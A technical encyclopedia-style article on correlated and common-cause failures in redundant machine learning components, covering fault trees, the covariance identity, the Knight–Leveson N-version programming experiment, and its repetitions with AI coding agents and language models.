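# Correlated and common-cause failures of redundant machine learning components

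## Redundancy, fault trees and the assumption of independent failure

Redundancy means giving two or more components the same job so that a system keeps working if some of them fail. Airliners carry more than one engine for this reason, and an automated car may look for pedestrians with both a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers now also use redundancy for machine learning components, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. One neural network may check another's output, or several language models may vote on an answer.

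The safety gained from redundancy depends on how often the components fail together. Suppose each of two detectors misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If their misses are independent, the pair misses one pedestrian in a million. If both detectors miss the same pedestrians, the pair still misses one in a thousand, and the second detector adds no safety. Safety calculations commonly start from the one-in-a-million figure, which is the product of the two separate probabilities (the independence product). Learned components often share training data, labels, sensors or a specification, so using the independence product for them needs to be justified.

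### A fault tree for a missed pedestrian

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted outcome down into the combinations of lower-level failures that cause it. Analysts build it backwards. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, tell the analyst to name the outcome, ask which immediate events are necessary and sufficient for it, and repeat the question in small steps until the causes need no further breakdown. For a car with two detectors the result might look like this:

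```
Vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian
└─ AND
   ├─ Camera detector misses
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ C1: camera delivers no usable image
   │     └─ C2: camera network overlooks the pedestrian
   └─ Lidar detector misses
      └─ OR
         ├─ L1: lidar delivers no usable scan
         └─ L2: lidar network overlooks the pedestrian
```

The outcome at the root is the top event. C1, C2, L1 and L2 are basic events, which the analysis does not break down further, so somebody has to supply their probabilities. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it happens.

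A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a group that no longer causes it. This tree has four minimal cut sets, each pairing one camera event with one lidar event. No single failure can therefore cause the top event, which is the reason for using two detectors. But if both sensors drew power from one supply, "supply fails" would belong under both OR gates and would be a minimal cut set by itself.

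Suppose C1 and L1 each have probability 0.0002, and C2 and L2 each have probability 0.0008. Each detector then misses with a probability of about 0.001. The usual calculation at the AND gate multiplies these two probabilities to get 0.000001.

### Three arrangements and what counts as failure

In the pedestrian example, the car brakes if either the camera or the lidar reports a person, so the system misses a pedestrian only when both detectors do. This design produces more false alarms, because either detector can stop the car when no one is there. The fault tree therefore combines the detectors' misses with an AND gate and their false alarms with an OR gate.

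Two-out-of-three voting needs agreement from two components, so a single faulty one can neither suppress a warning nor raise one. The system fails when at least two of the three fail, which an analyst can draw as three AND gates under an OR gate or as a single combination gate marked with the number two. For independent components with equal failure probability *p*, the system fails with probability 3*p*²(1−*p*) + *p*³, or about 0.000003 at *p* = 0.001. This makes it about three times as likely to miss a pedestrian as a pair in which either component suffices, which designers accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Where many different wrong answers are possible, two failed components may disagree and so may not produce a wrong majority. For this reason, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on voting among language-model agents, treats "any two have failed" as a conservative approximation.

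The voter can also fail. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) analysed a real industrial controller with three processing channels and a majority voter. Of the 59 minimal cut sets in its fault tree, 58 are pairs and one is the voter alone. Likewise, in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure probability below the voter's. A voter that failed once in 10,000 decisions would contribute over thirty times as much risk as the three independent components whose votes it counted.

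One component can also check another. The system then fails when the first component errs and the checker misses the error. A checker that rejects correct outputs causes a different failure, an unnecessary stop. This is again an AND gate, but the probability for its second input should be the checker's miss rate on the first component's errors, which can be far higher than the checker's overall miss rate. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend writing such an event as "B given the occurrence of A". The Simplex arrangement, in which a safety layer guards a machine-learning layer, aims to keep the checker free of faults by design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) examines a version in which the safety layer also uses information from the learned layer, so its analysis can no longer assume that the safety layer is free of faults.

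### Independence and the covariance identity

Two events are statistically independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Equivalently, learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. This is a demanding condition for the two detectors. If their failures were independent, an engineer who learned that the camera network had missed a person would have no reason to think the lidar network more likely than usual to miss the same person.

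Standard practice relies heavily on the assumption of independent failure. In the controller that Portinale and Bobbio studied, each processor has a 0.17535 chance of having failed after 400,000 hours, and the fault tree puts the chance that both processors in any given pair have failed at 0.03075, the square of that figure. They call the independence requirement the method's major weak point. The car industry's safety standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), lets a developer divide a safety requirement between redundant elements and build each to a less stringent level, provided the elements have "sufficient independence".

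The error from assuming independence has an exact expression. Let *F*₁ equal 1 when the first component fails on an input and 0 when it passes, and define *F*₂ the same way for the second. The covariance of *F*₁ and *F*₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of *F*₁*F*₂ is just the probability that both fail, so

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂).

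Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state this result for systems of language-model agents, but it holds for any two components and assumes nothing about why they fail. Dividing the covariance by √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂)) gives the failure correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for uncorrelated fail/pass records and 1 for identical ones. When both components have the same failure probability *p*,

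P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1−*p*).

If two components each fail with probability *p* = 0.001 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.000001. A failure correlation of 0.1 adds 0.0000999 to that probability, making it about 100 times as large.

| Failure correlation | P(both fail) | Multiple of the independence product | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
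|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.000002 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.000101 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% |

If two components each fail on one in a thousand demands, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, which would count as weak in most fields, means that the backup fails on about one in ten of the occasions when it is needed. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure probability, so anyone who quotes one in a million is implicitly claiming to know that the correlation is smaller than that. Positive correlation can raise the joint probability a thousandfold, while negative correlation can lower it by at most one in a million.

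More reliable components do not solve the problem. At a fixed correlation of 0.1, halving *p* divides the joint failure probability calculated under independence by four, but only roughly halves the true one, because the term *ρp* dominates.

Comparisons of *ρ* need care when the two failure rates differ, because *ρ* can be modest even when the backup never helps. If one detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand and its backup misses one in a hundred, *ρ* cannot exceed about 0.31, even if the backup misses everyone the first detector misses.

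Much of the appeal of multiplying two components' failure probabilities is that it seems to reduce the testing needed. About 3,000 test inputs without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that a component fails less than once in a thousand inputs. Directly supporting a claim of one in a million for the pair would take about three million inputs without a joint failure. Multiplication appears to support the same claim with only about 3,000 tests of each component, but this depends on the covariance between their failures, which nobody has measured.

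### Opposite errors at AND gates and OR gates

Suppose two detectors each miss 1,000 of the same million pedestrians. If their failures are independent, on average one pedestrian is missed by both detectors and 1,999 are missed by at least one. With a failure correlation of 0.1, about 101 are missed by both and about 1,899 by at least one. The total number of misses is 2,000 in either case, but the correlation concentrates them on fewer people.

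When failures are positively dependent, assuming independence understates the failure probability at an AND gate, where both components must fail, by a factor of 101 in this example. At an OR gate, where either failure is enough, the same assumption overstates the failure probability, but only by about 5% here and always by less than a factor of two for two equally reliable components. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two components in series, where both must work. Under positive dependence, multiplying their reliabilities understates the reliability of the system. An engineer used to components in series may therefore have good reason to treat multiplication as cautious, and be badly wrong in the redundant part of the same tree, where multiplying failure probabilities understates the chance of joint failure.

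Correlated failures also make voting less effective, but with three components the pairwise correlations don't determine the system failure rate, because they leave open how often all three fail at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with two-out-of-three voting among agents that each fail 39% of the time. The system would fail 33.8% of the time if failures were independent, and about 37% of the time under one joint distribution consistent with the association they measured. The relative error is under a tenth, since failures this common leave little room for a large proportional increase. But voting lowers the failure rate by only about two percentage points in this example, instead of the roughly five expected under independence.

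### Coincident, correlated, common-cause and cascading failures

A coincident failure occurs when two or more components fail on the same input, for any reason. If a camera and a lidar both miss the same cyclist, the failure is coincident even if it happened by chance. Correlated failures are coincident failures that occur more often than the independence product predicts, such as 101 shared misses in a million inputs when the product predicts one. Correlation can only be judged over many inputs, so nobody can tell from a single crash whether the failures behind it were correlated.

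A common-cause failure has one shared source, such as road spray that coats both sensors. Stamatelatos and colleagues give hardware examples, including check valves that a crew installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. They reserve the term for causes that the tree does not already show as separate events, so it would not cover the shared power supply drawn in the pedestrian tree.

In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's. Suppose the lidar network searches only the regions that the camera network has marked as interesting. If the camera network fails to mark a pedestrian, the lidar network will miss that person too, although it might have found them on its own. exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, a consultancy's guide to the car standard, separates cascading from common-cause failures and calls failures "dependent" when their joint probability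 is not the simple product of their separate probabilities. Usage varies, however. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes software in which a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, can trigger its faults either simultaneously or in a cascade. The software treats all other faults as independent, so its result omits any dependence that analysts have not declared.

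Such dependences are easy to overlook in perception systems. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, worked through an invented but realistic car with two redundant sensors. Their fault tree lists occlusion as a trigger for failures of the first sensor and dense traffic as a trigger for failures of the second, and it treats the two as independent basic events. Dense traffic also causes occlusion. When they put that link into a different kind of model, the estimated sensitivity of system failure to occlusion rose by about 30%, a change they attribute to traffic density acting on both sides. (The beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also take down its partners, is the commonest way to put such sharing back into a fault tree.)

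### Why a copy of a learned component is no backup

Redundancy has worked best against wear. Two identical pumps corrode at somewhat different rates, so one is usually still running when the other stops. A trained network with fixed weights, however, always computes the same output from the same input. Adding a second copy protects against a crashed computer. But if the first copy overlooks a pedestrian in an image, the second will overlook the same pedestrian when given that image, so their failures on identical inputs have a correlation of 1.

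*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a learned sign detector that is "both deterministic and systematic in its behavior", but the fault tree treats the detector's misses as random failures with a constant probability. That probability therefore has to be read as the long-run share of wrong responses to images drawn at random from the input space. Only the choice of image is random, so if the mix of images changes, say from day to night, the probability changes even though the network stays the same.

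A detector's misses in successive frames of one scene also can't be assumed independent, because the frames resemble each other. If the misses were independent, a detector that misses a sign in one frame with probability 0.01 would miss it in three successive frames with probability 0.000001. In the worst case that *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* describes, the detector fails throughout the sequence, and the logic that waits for confirmation then rejects the sign.

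Copies of one language model fail on many of the same tasks, even though language models often sample their output, which can add some randomness. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two instances of mistral-small-24b in sequence. Both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either did, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. The second instance worked from what the first handed over, so some of the shared failures may have cascaded from the first. Sharing a model also contributed, since the association between failures fell significantly when a different model replaced the second instance.

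Whether two deterministic components fail independently depends on how much the set of inputs on which one fails overlaps with the set on which the other fails. The smaller the overlap, the more protection redundancy provides. An obvious way to try to keep it small is to have different people build the components separately. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea on conventional programs in the 1980s and found far more coincident failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

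## The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition with AI coding agents

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several people or teams write separate programs for one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. The programs are written separately because, unlike copies, they might then contain different mistakes. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. By the mid-1980s engineers were using a two-program form of it in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

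Its advocates hoped to save money as well. If voting made the system reliable, each program could be less reliable, and its developers could spend less on checking it. Someone even suggested that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order. These hopes rested on multiplying the programs' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, which makes mediocre programs look very reliable in combination.

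John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, suspected that programmers working separately would still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. Earlier experimenters had found shared faults, but none had set out to test whether versions failed independently, and some had taken agreement between two versions as proof that both were correct. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment designed specifically to test independence.

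### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The experiment used a small missile-defence problem from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar points in a plane and a set of parameters, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric. For example, one is true if some three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius, and another is true if some three consecutive points form an angle far enough from 180 degrees. The program then combines the 15 results in a 15-by-15 table, which it reduces to a yes or a no. Including the intermediate results, there are 241 true/false values to check.

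Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a fresh set of tests because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

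Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on a million further random inputs. Their outputs were compared with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already undergone several million tests in the earlier experiment. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's. This definition is strict because only the launch decision would matter outside the program, and many of the recorded failures may not have changed that decision. Knight and Leveson estimated that the million inputs represented about 20 years of operation, assuming that each input is an unusual radar event and that such events occur every ten minutes.

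The students wrote good programs. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times. A program that unreliable has only about a 14% chance of passing the 200 random tests required for inclusion in the experiment. Version 22 has a large effect on every average.

### The test of independence

Programs that fail independently will still sometimes fail together, so the question is how often they should. Let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the programs' separate failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

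P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇) = 0.981165.

The probability that exactly one program fails is

P₁ = the sum over all programs of P₀ × *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*) = 0.018708.

What remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P(more) = 1 − P₀ − P₁ = 0.000127.

A million tests should therefore contain about 127 on which two or more programs fail. The count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was 1,255. Knight and Leveson's statistic divides the excess by the standard deviation,

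*z* = (*K* − *n*P(more)) / √(*n*P(more)(1 − P(more))),

where *K* is the observed count and *n* the number of tests. They reported *z* = 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count nearer 126. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen confidence level of 99%.

A *z* of 100 rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the effect. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 that independence predicts. The ratio grows quickly when more programs are involved. Independence predicts that three or more programs would fail together on fewer than one of the million tests, but this happened on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

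Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 323 × 936 / 1,000,000, or about 0.3. In fact they shared all 323, so version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Yet the correlation between their failures is only 0.59, which is the highest value possible for two programs with such unequal failure rates.

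Other pairs showed little or no excess of joint failures. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same test as a Virginia program. Version 22 failed often, but it failed together with version 6 on only 15 tests, compared with the 11 expected by chance. The tenfold excess is an average over pairs whose failures ranged from complete overlap to none, and nobody could have known beforehand how much a given pair would overlap.

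### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which were shared by two or more programs. They described two of the shared faults in detail.

Several conditions require the program to compare angles. Four of the 27 programmers compared the angles' cosines instead, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the specification required all comparisons of real numbers to use a supplied function that compares only six significant digits, and the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. For example, angles of 3.14079 and 3.14119 radians differ to six digits, but their cosines, about −0.9999997 and −0.9999999, are the same to six digits. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests, so programmers can evidently share a mistake without their programs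 failing together very often.

The other fault concerned three points on a straight line. Three points are in line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, which puts that point between the other two, or zero, which puts it at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and, because the surrounding code differed, 37 in another. All 37 occurred on inputs that also made the first program fail.

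Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code and found that apparently different logical errors also produced correlated failures. They attributed this to special cases among the inputs that are troublesome for several parts of the solution at once. For instance, three points almost in line might cause errors in one programmer's angle calculation and another's area calculation. They inferred that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such failures.

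Error masking can also make programs fail together, even when they share no common difficulty. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains it with logical OR operations, of which the launch interceptor problem contains many. Most of the problem's conditions are true if at least one group of points qualifies, so a program that misjudges one group still gives the right value if another group qualifies. Its error becomes visible only on inputs where no other group qualifies, and those inputs are the same for every program. Unrelated internal errors therefore cause failures on the same inputs, in this problem perhaps ten or a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Bishop thought the launch interceptor problem might be close to a worst case for masking. However, dependent failures still limited what voting achieved in later experiments with flight-control and navigation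 programs, which had little scope for masking.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quoted them at length and answered point by point.

The main criticism was that the experiment had measured a casual programming process and its "classroom programmers". Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance, and Joseph called 200 random acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They said the 200 tests were an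 experimental artefact to make sure that the programs were usable, and that the students had done the real testing themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their original paper, which had described the same tests as equivalent to a very elaborate testing process for production software.

The critics were at least partly right about process. Lyu later ran a flight-control experiment with tighter rules for communication and two rounds of acceptance testing. Bishop counts 11 of its 12 programs as fault-free, and about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about three for the 1986 programs. A better process leaves fewer faults that can cause coincident failures, but the remaining failures may still be correlated. Knight and Leveson cited work by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

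Avizienis and Lyu also claimed a contrary result from their own experiment, which used six programs in six languages. They found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. But counting identical faults is not the same as counting coincident failures, as the cosine fault and the 1990 analysis show in opposite ways, and Knight and Leveson could find no test of independence in the published papers. A NASA-led group that included Kelly ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. That replication is Knight and Leveson's best answer to complaints about their students or methods.

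Joseph raised a better objection about voting. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and that voting on each of the 241 values separately did not change the results. Which definition is right depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. The Gothenburg railway could turn its signals red, but an aircraft in flight has no such option unless there is a backup procedure, as on the A310.

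The critics objected to the experiment's scale, comparing the six-page launch interceptor specification with their own 64-page one. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left programmers less freedom to write different programs. The critics also objected that the students had similar backgrounds. Knight and Leveson replied that every shared fault they had examined involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart, and that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that correlated with those of a student with none.

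### Three versions against one good one

Knight and Leveson never concluded that N-version programming was useless. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, went further and argued that three ordinary programs with a vote are more reliable than one excellent program that cost as much to develop, even though the three programs' failures are correlated. He also argued that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

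The 1986 programs give this some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed 698 times in a million on average, while a group of three using majority voting failed 37 times on average. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of 19. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600. Voting was a real improvement, but an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated it.

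It is harder to say whether three programs were a better use of effort than a single program given three times the work, because nobody in 1986 wrote such a program. Six programs never failed, and any of those would have beaten the average trio. Bishop treats the choice as a gamble. If a program is free of faults with probability *p*, at least two of three are free of faults with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). At the 1986 rate of six in 27, that is about 13%, compared with 22% for a single program, and the trio has better odds only when *p* exceeds one half. A trio can also outvote faults that do not overlap, which improves its odds considerably, but the size of that benefit depends on how much the faults overlap, which the designer does not know.

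Littlewood and colleagues then tested Hatton's claim that the advantage grows with quality. They imitated a better development process by deleting the worst programs from the 1986 set one at a time. Without version 22, the factor of 19 fell to 11. It fell to 7 after four deletions, then rose to 47 after nine. With the NASA programs, run under six sets of conditions, the advantage mostly shrank as quality improved. It was 64-fold where single programs failed about 6 times in a thousand, but only twofold where they failed about 4 times in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed for this purpose, but the disagreement is enough to refute any general rule. In a later survey, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe the evidence for some gain as clear and the size of the gain as disputed.

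A larger vote would have done much better. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. This had little practical use when people wrote the programs, because few projects could afford three versions, let alone 27.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

AI coding agents make extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the 1986 specification word for word, with 15 worked examples and the comparison function. Each agent was a language model with a harness, which is software that lets the model read files, run code and correct its own errors. The study combined 23 models, spread over five harnesses, with three target languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 resulting configurations produced one program.

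Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In twelve of the other 21 attempts, the agent never delivered the required program. In five the program crashed at once, and in four it gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs were then run on a million random tests, and their answers were checked against a new reference program in Python. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, including all of those from OpenAI's Codex harness. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) remarks that the agents' error rates look much lower than those of the 1986 students, but that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower rates.

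Ron and colleagues again found that programs did not fail independently. They observed 429 coincidences, meaning tests on which two or more programs failed, compared with the 115.36 expected under independence (*z* = 29.2). This excess, a factor of 3.7, is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986 because a single program failed 10,469 times, and the expected number of coincidences rises with every program's failure rate. For the other 47 programs, the expected number is about 31, while the observed number stays above 400. The gap is wider still among the 17 Rust programs, which had 419 coincidences compared with five expected under independence.

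Changing the agent or the programming language did little to stop programs from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues paired programs from different harnesses and found 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. For pairs in different languages, the figure was 81 out of 146. The programs came from different companies' models and shared no code, but pairs with identical failures provided no more redundancy than two copies of the same program.

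### One bad program and a block of 419 inputs

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and simulated a majority vote in each. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group failed 131 times. The vote never failed in 11,844 of the groups.

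Much of the improvement in the average comes from the program with 10,469 failures. The other 47 programs average 173 failures, compared with 387 for all 48. This program is the counterpart of version 22 and had about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance tests. Voting masks most failures of a program like this because the other two programs outvote it nearly every time.

Voting does not remove the remaining failures. No trio failed more than 419 times, and many failed exactly 419 times, because the same programs fail on a block of 419 inputs. The published counts of pairs and trios are consistent with each other if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the entire block. Any trio containing at least two of those 18 then fails on all 419 inputs, and this arrangement reproduces the count of 11,844 flawless trios exactly. A random program has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a random trio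 has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them, so triple redundancy lowered the chance of failure from the experiment's most important shared fault by about six percentage points. In the same reconstruction, trios without the outlier average about 123 failures, so voting reduces failures relative to single programs by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
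|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests with two or more failures, expected | 127 | 115 |
| Tests with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, trio with a vote | 37 | 131 |
| The same two averages without the worst program | 354 and 32 | 173 and about 123 |

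The count of flawless trios needs a similar discount. Of the 11,844, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed individually, which guarantees a flawless trio. Only the remaining 1,548, about 9% of all trios, are flawless because their programs fail on different inputs and correct one another, which is what N-version programming is supposed to provide.

A vote among all 48 programs would have been correct on all 419 inputs in the block, by 30 to 18. If 25 of the 48 agents had made the mistake, the vote would have been wrong on all 419, and adding more agents of the same kind would not have helped.

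### An ambiguous specification or bad geometry

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults suggests a different cause. If the specification were the main cause, clarifying it would remove most of the shared failures.

The failures are concentrated in conditions 9 and 14. Condition 9 is true if three points, a set number of places apart in the list, "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the three points. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are identical unless the triangle has an obtuse angle, and they can be very different if the triangle is nearly flat. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has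 a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

The specification's wording does not explain that error, since it does not mention a circle through the points and no reasonable reading of "contained within" requires one. The mistake is of the same type as the one in 1986, when the programmer handled typical triangles but forgot the case where the points lie on a straight line.

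The specification is ambiguous about conditions 3 and 10. They are true if an angle is less than π − ε or greater than π + ε, and the glossary allows the programmer to measure the angle in either direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it occasionally changes the result when numbers are compared to six significant digits, because the program is then rounding different numbers. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program. Ron and colleagues counted the borderline disagreements as failures, although neither program is clearly wrong. Bishop had already observed that such discrepancies would do little harm in a working interceptor, since fresh radar data would resolve them within a few cycles.

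The gap has little effect on the total, however. The Rust programs failed only in conditions 9 and 14, and they alone account for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, which leaves at most ten due to ambiguity or any other cause. Nearly all the shared failures in this experiment came from a common mistake in geometry.

In other experiments, the specification caused most of the faults. In a German experiment with reactor-protection software that Bishop reviews, 10 of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing came from the specification, and in a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, all of the remaining faults did. Better drafting can fix an omission in the specification, but a geometry mistake that 18 agents make from a clear text requires a warning about the special case or a test that includes flat triangles. The designer has to know about the mistake before adding either.

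### Twelve models on 224 problems

Both launch interceptor experiments used the same small problem, which has a peculiar structure. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, a filter similar to the 1986 acceptance tests.

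For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did.

They then measured how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement that voting would have brought if failures were independent. A value of 1 would mean that the independence product had predicted the improvement correctly. The value was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. The share of cases in which the output was right on every test rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five.

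The choice of model mattered most. Groups of three from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, and groups of five only 0.24, whereas mixed groups achieved 0.44 at either size. Mixing languages raised the figure for three programs from 0.37 to 0.44. Mixing prompts, which included an instruction to find an unconventional solution, raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs. However, no combination was more reliable than the best model by itself. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the strongest mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Hatton's argument depends on this comparison, and here the result favors using one good version, at least for anyone who knows in advance which version that is.

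Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, many programs counted through a large number step by step instead of using a direct formula, so they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. On another, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on the same bad shortcut. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Because programs that share a mistake can fail in different patterns, a low measured overlap is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it appears.

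The twelve models did not include the largest available at the time, and contest problems are short. Nogueira and colleagues regard short, precise problems as the best case for independence, because they contain no ambiguity that different models could misread in the same way. But a 50-line problem arguably also leaves little room for different designs, a complaint Avizienis made about the launch interceptor problem. A more troublesome limitation is that the calculation of chance overlap treats all tests within a category as equally hard. If some are harder than others, two programs will both tend to fail on the hard ones, so they will fail together more often than predicted even if the models that wrote them made no common mistake.

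## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, presented a theory of how uneven difficulty produces correlated failures. It predates the Knight–Leveson paper, and almost no data existed at the time to test the theory.

### The difficulty function

The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the fraction of programs that would fail on *x* if a very large number of programmers each wrote one for the same specification. It is also the probability that a single program fails on *x* when it is picked at random from all the programs they might have written. Difficulty depends on the development process as well as the input, because better tools or a clearer specification can make a hard input easy.

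Two programmers who work separately correspond to two independent picks. On any one input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².

In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for that average, one program fails with probability E[θ] and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

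P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two components would both fail on an input if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, failures are dependent even when the components are developed entirely separately.

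Separately built components that receive the same inputs are like two coins tossed under the same condition. Under one condition, each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins share a condition, even though neither influences the other.

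Programs that rarely fail can still have correlated failures if they fail on the same few inputs. Programs that failed with probability 0.4 on every input would fail independently despite their high failure rate.

### A worked example with rare hard inputs

Suppose that 99% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.0001 and the other 1% have a difficulty of 0.3.

| Inputs | Share | Difficulty | Contribution to one component's failure rate | Contribution to the joint failure rate |
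|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0009 |
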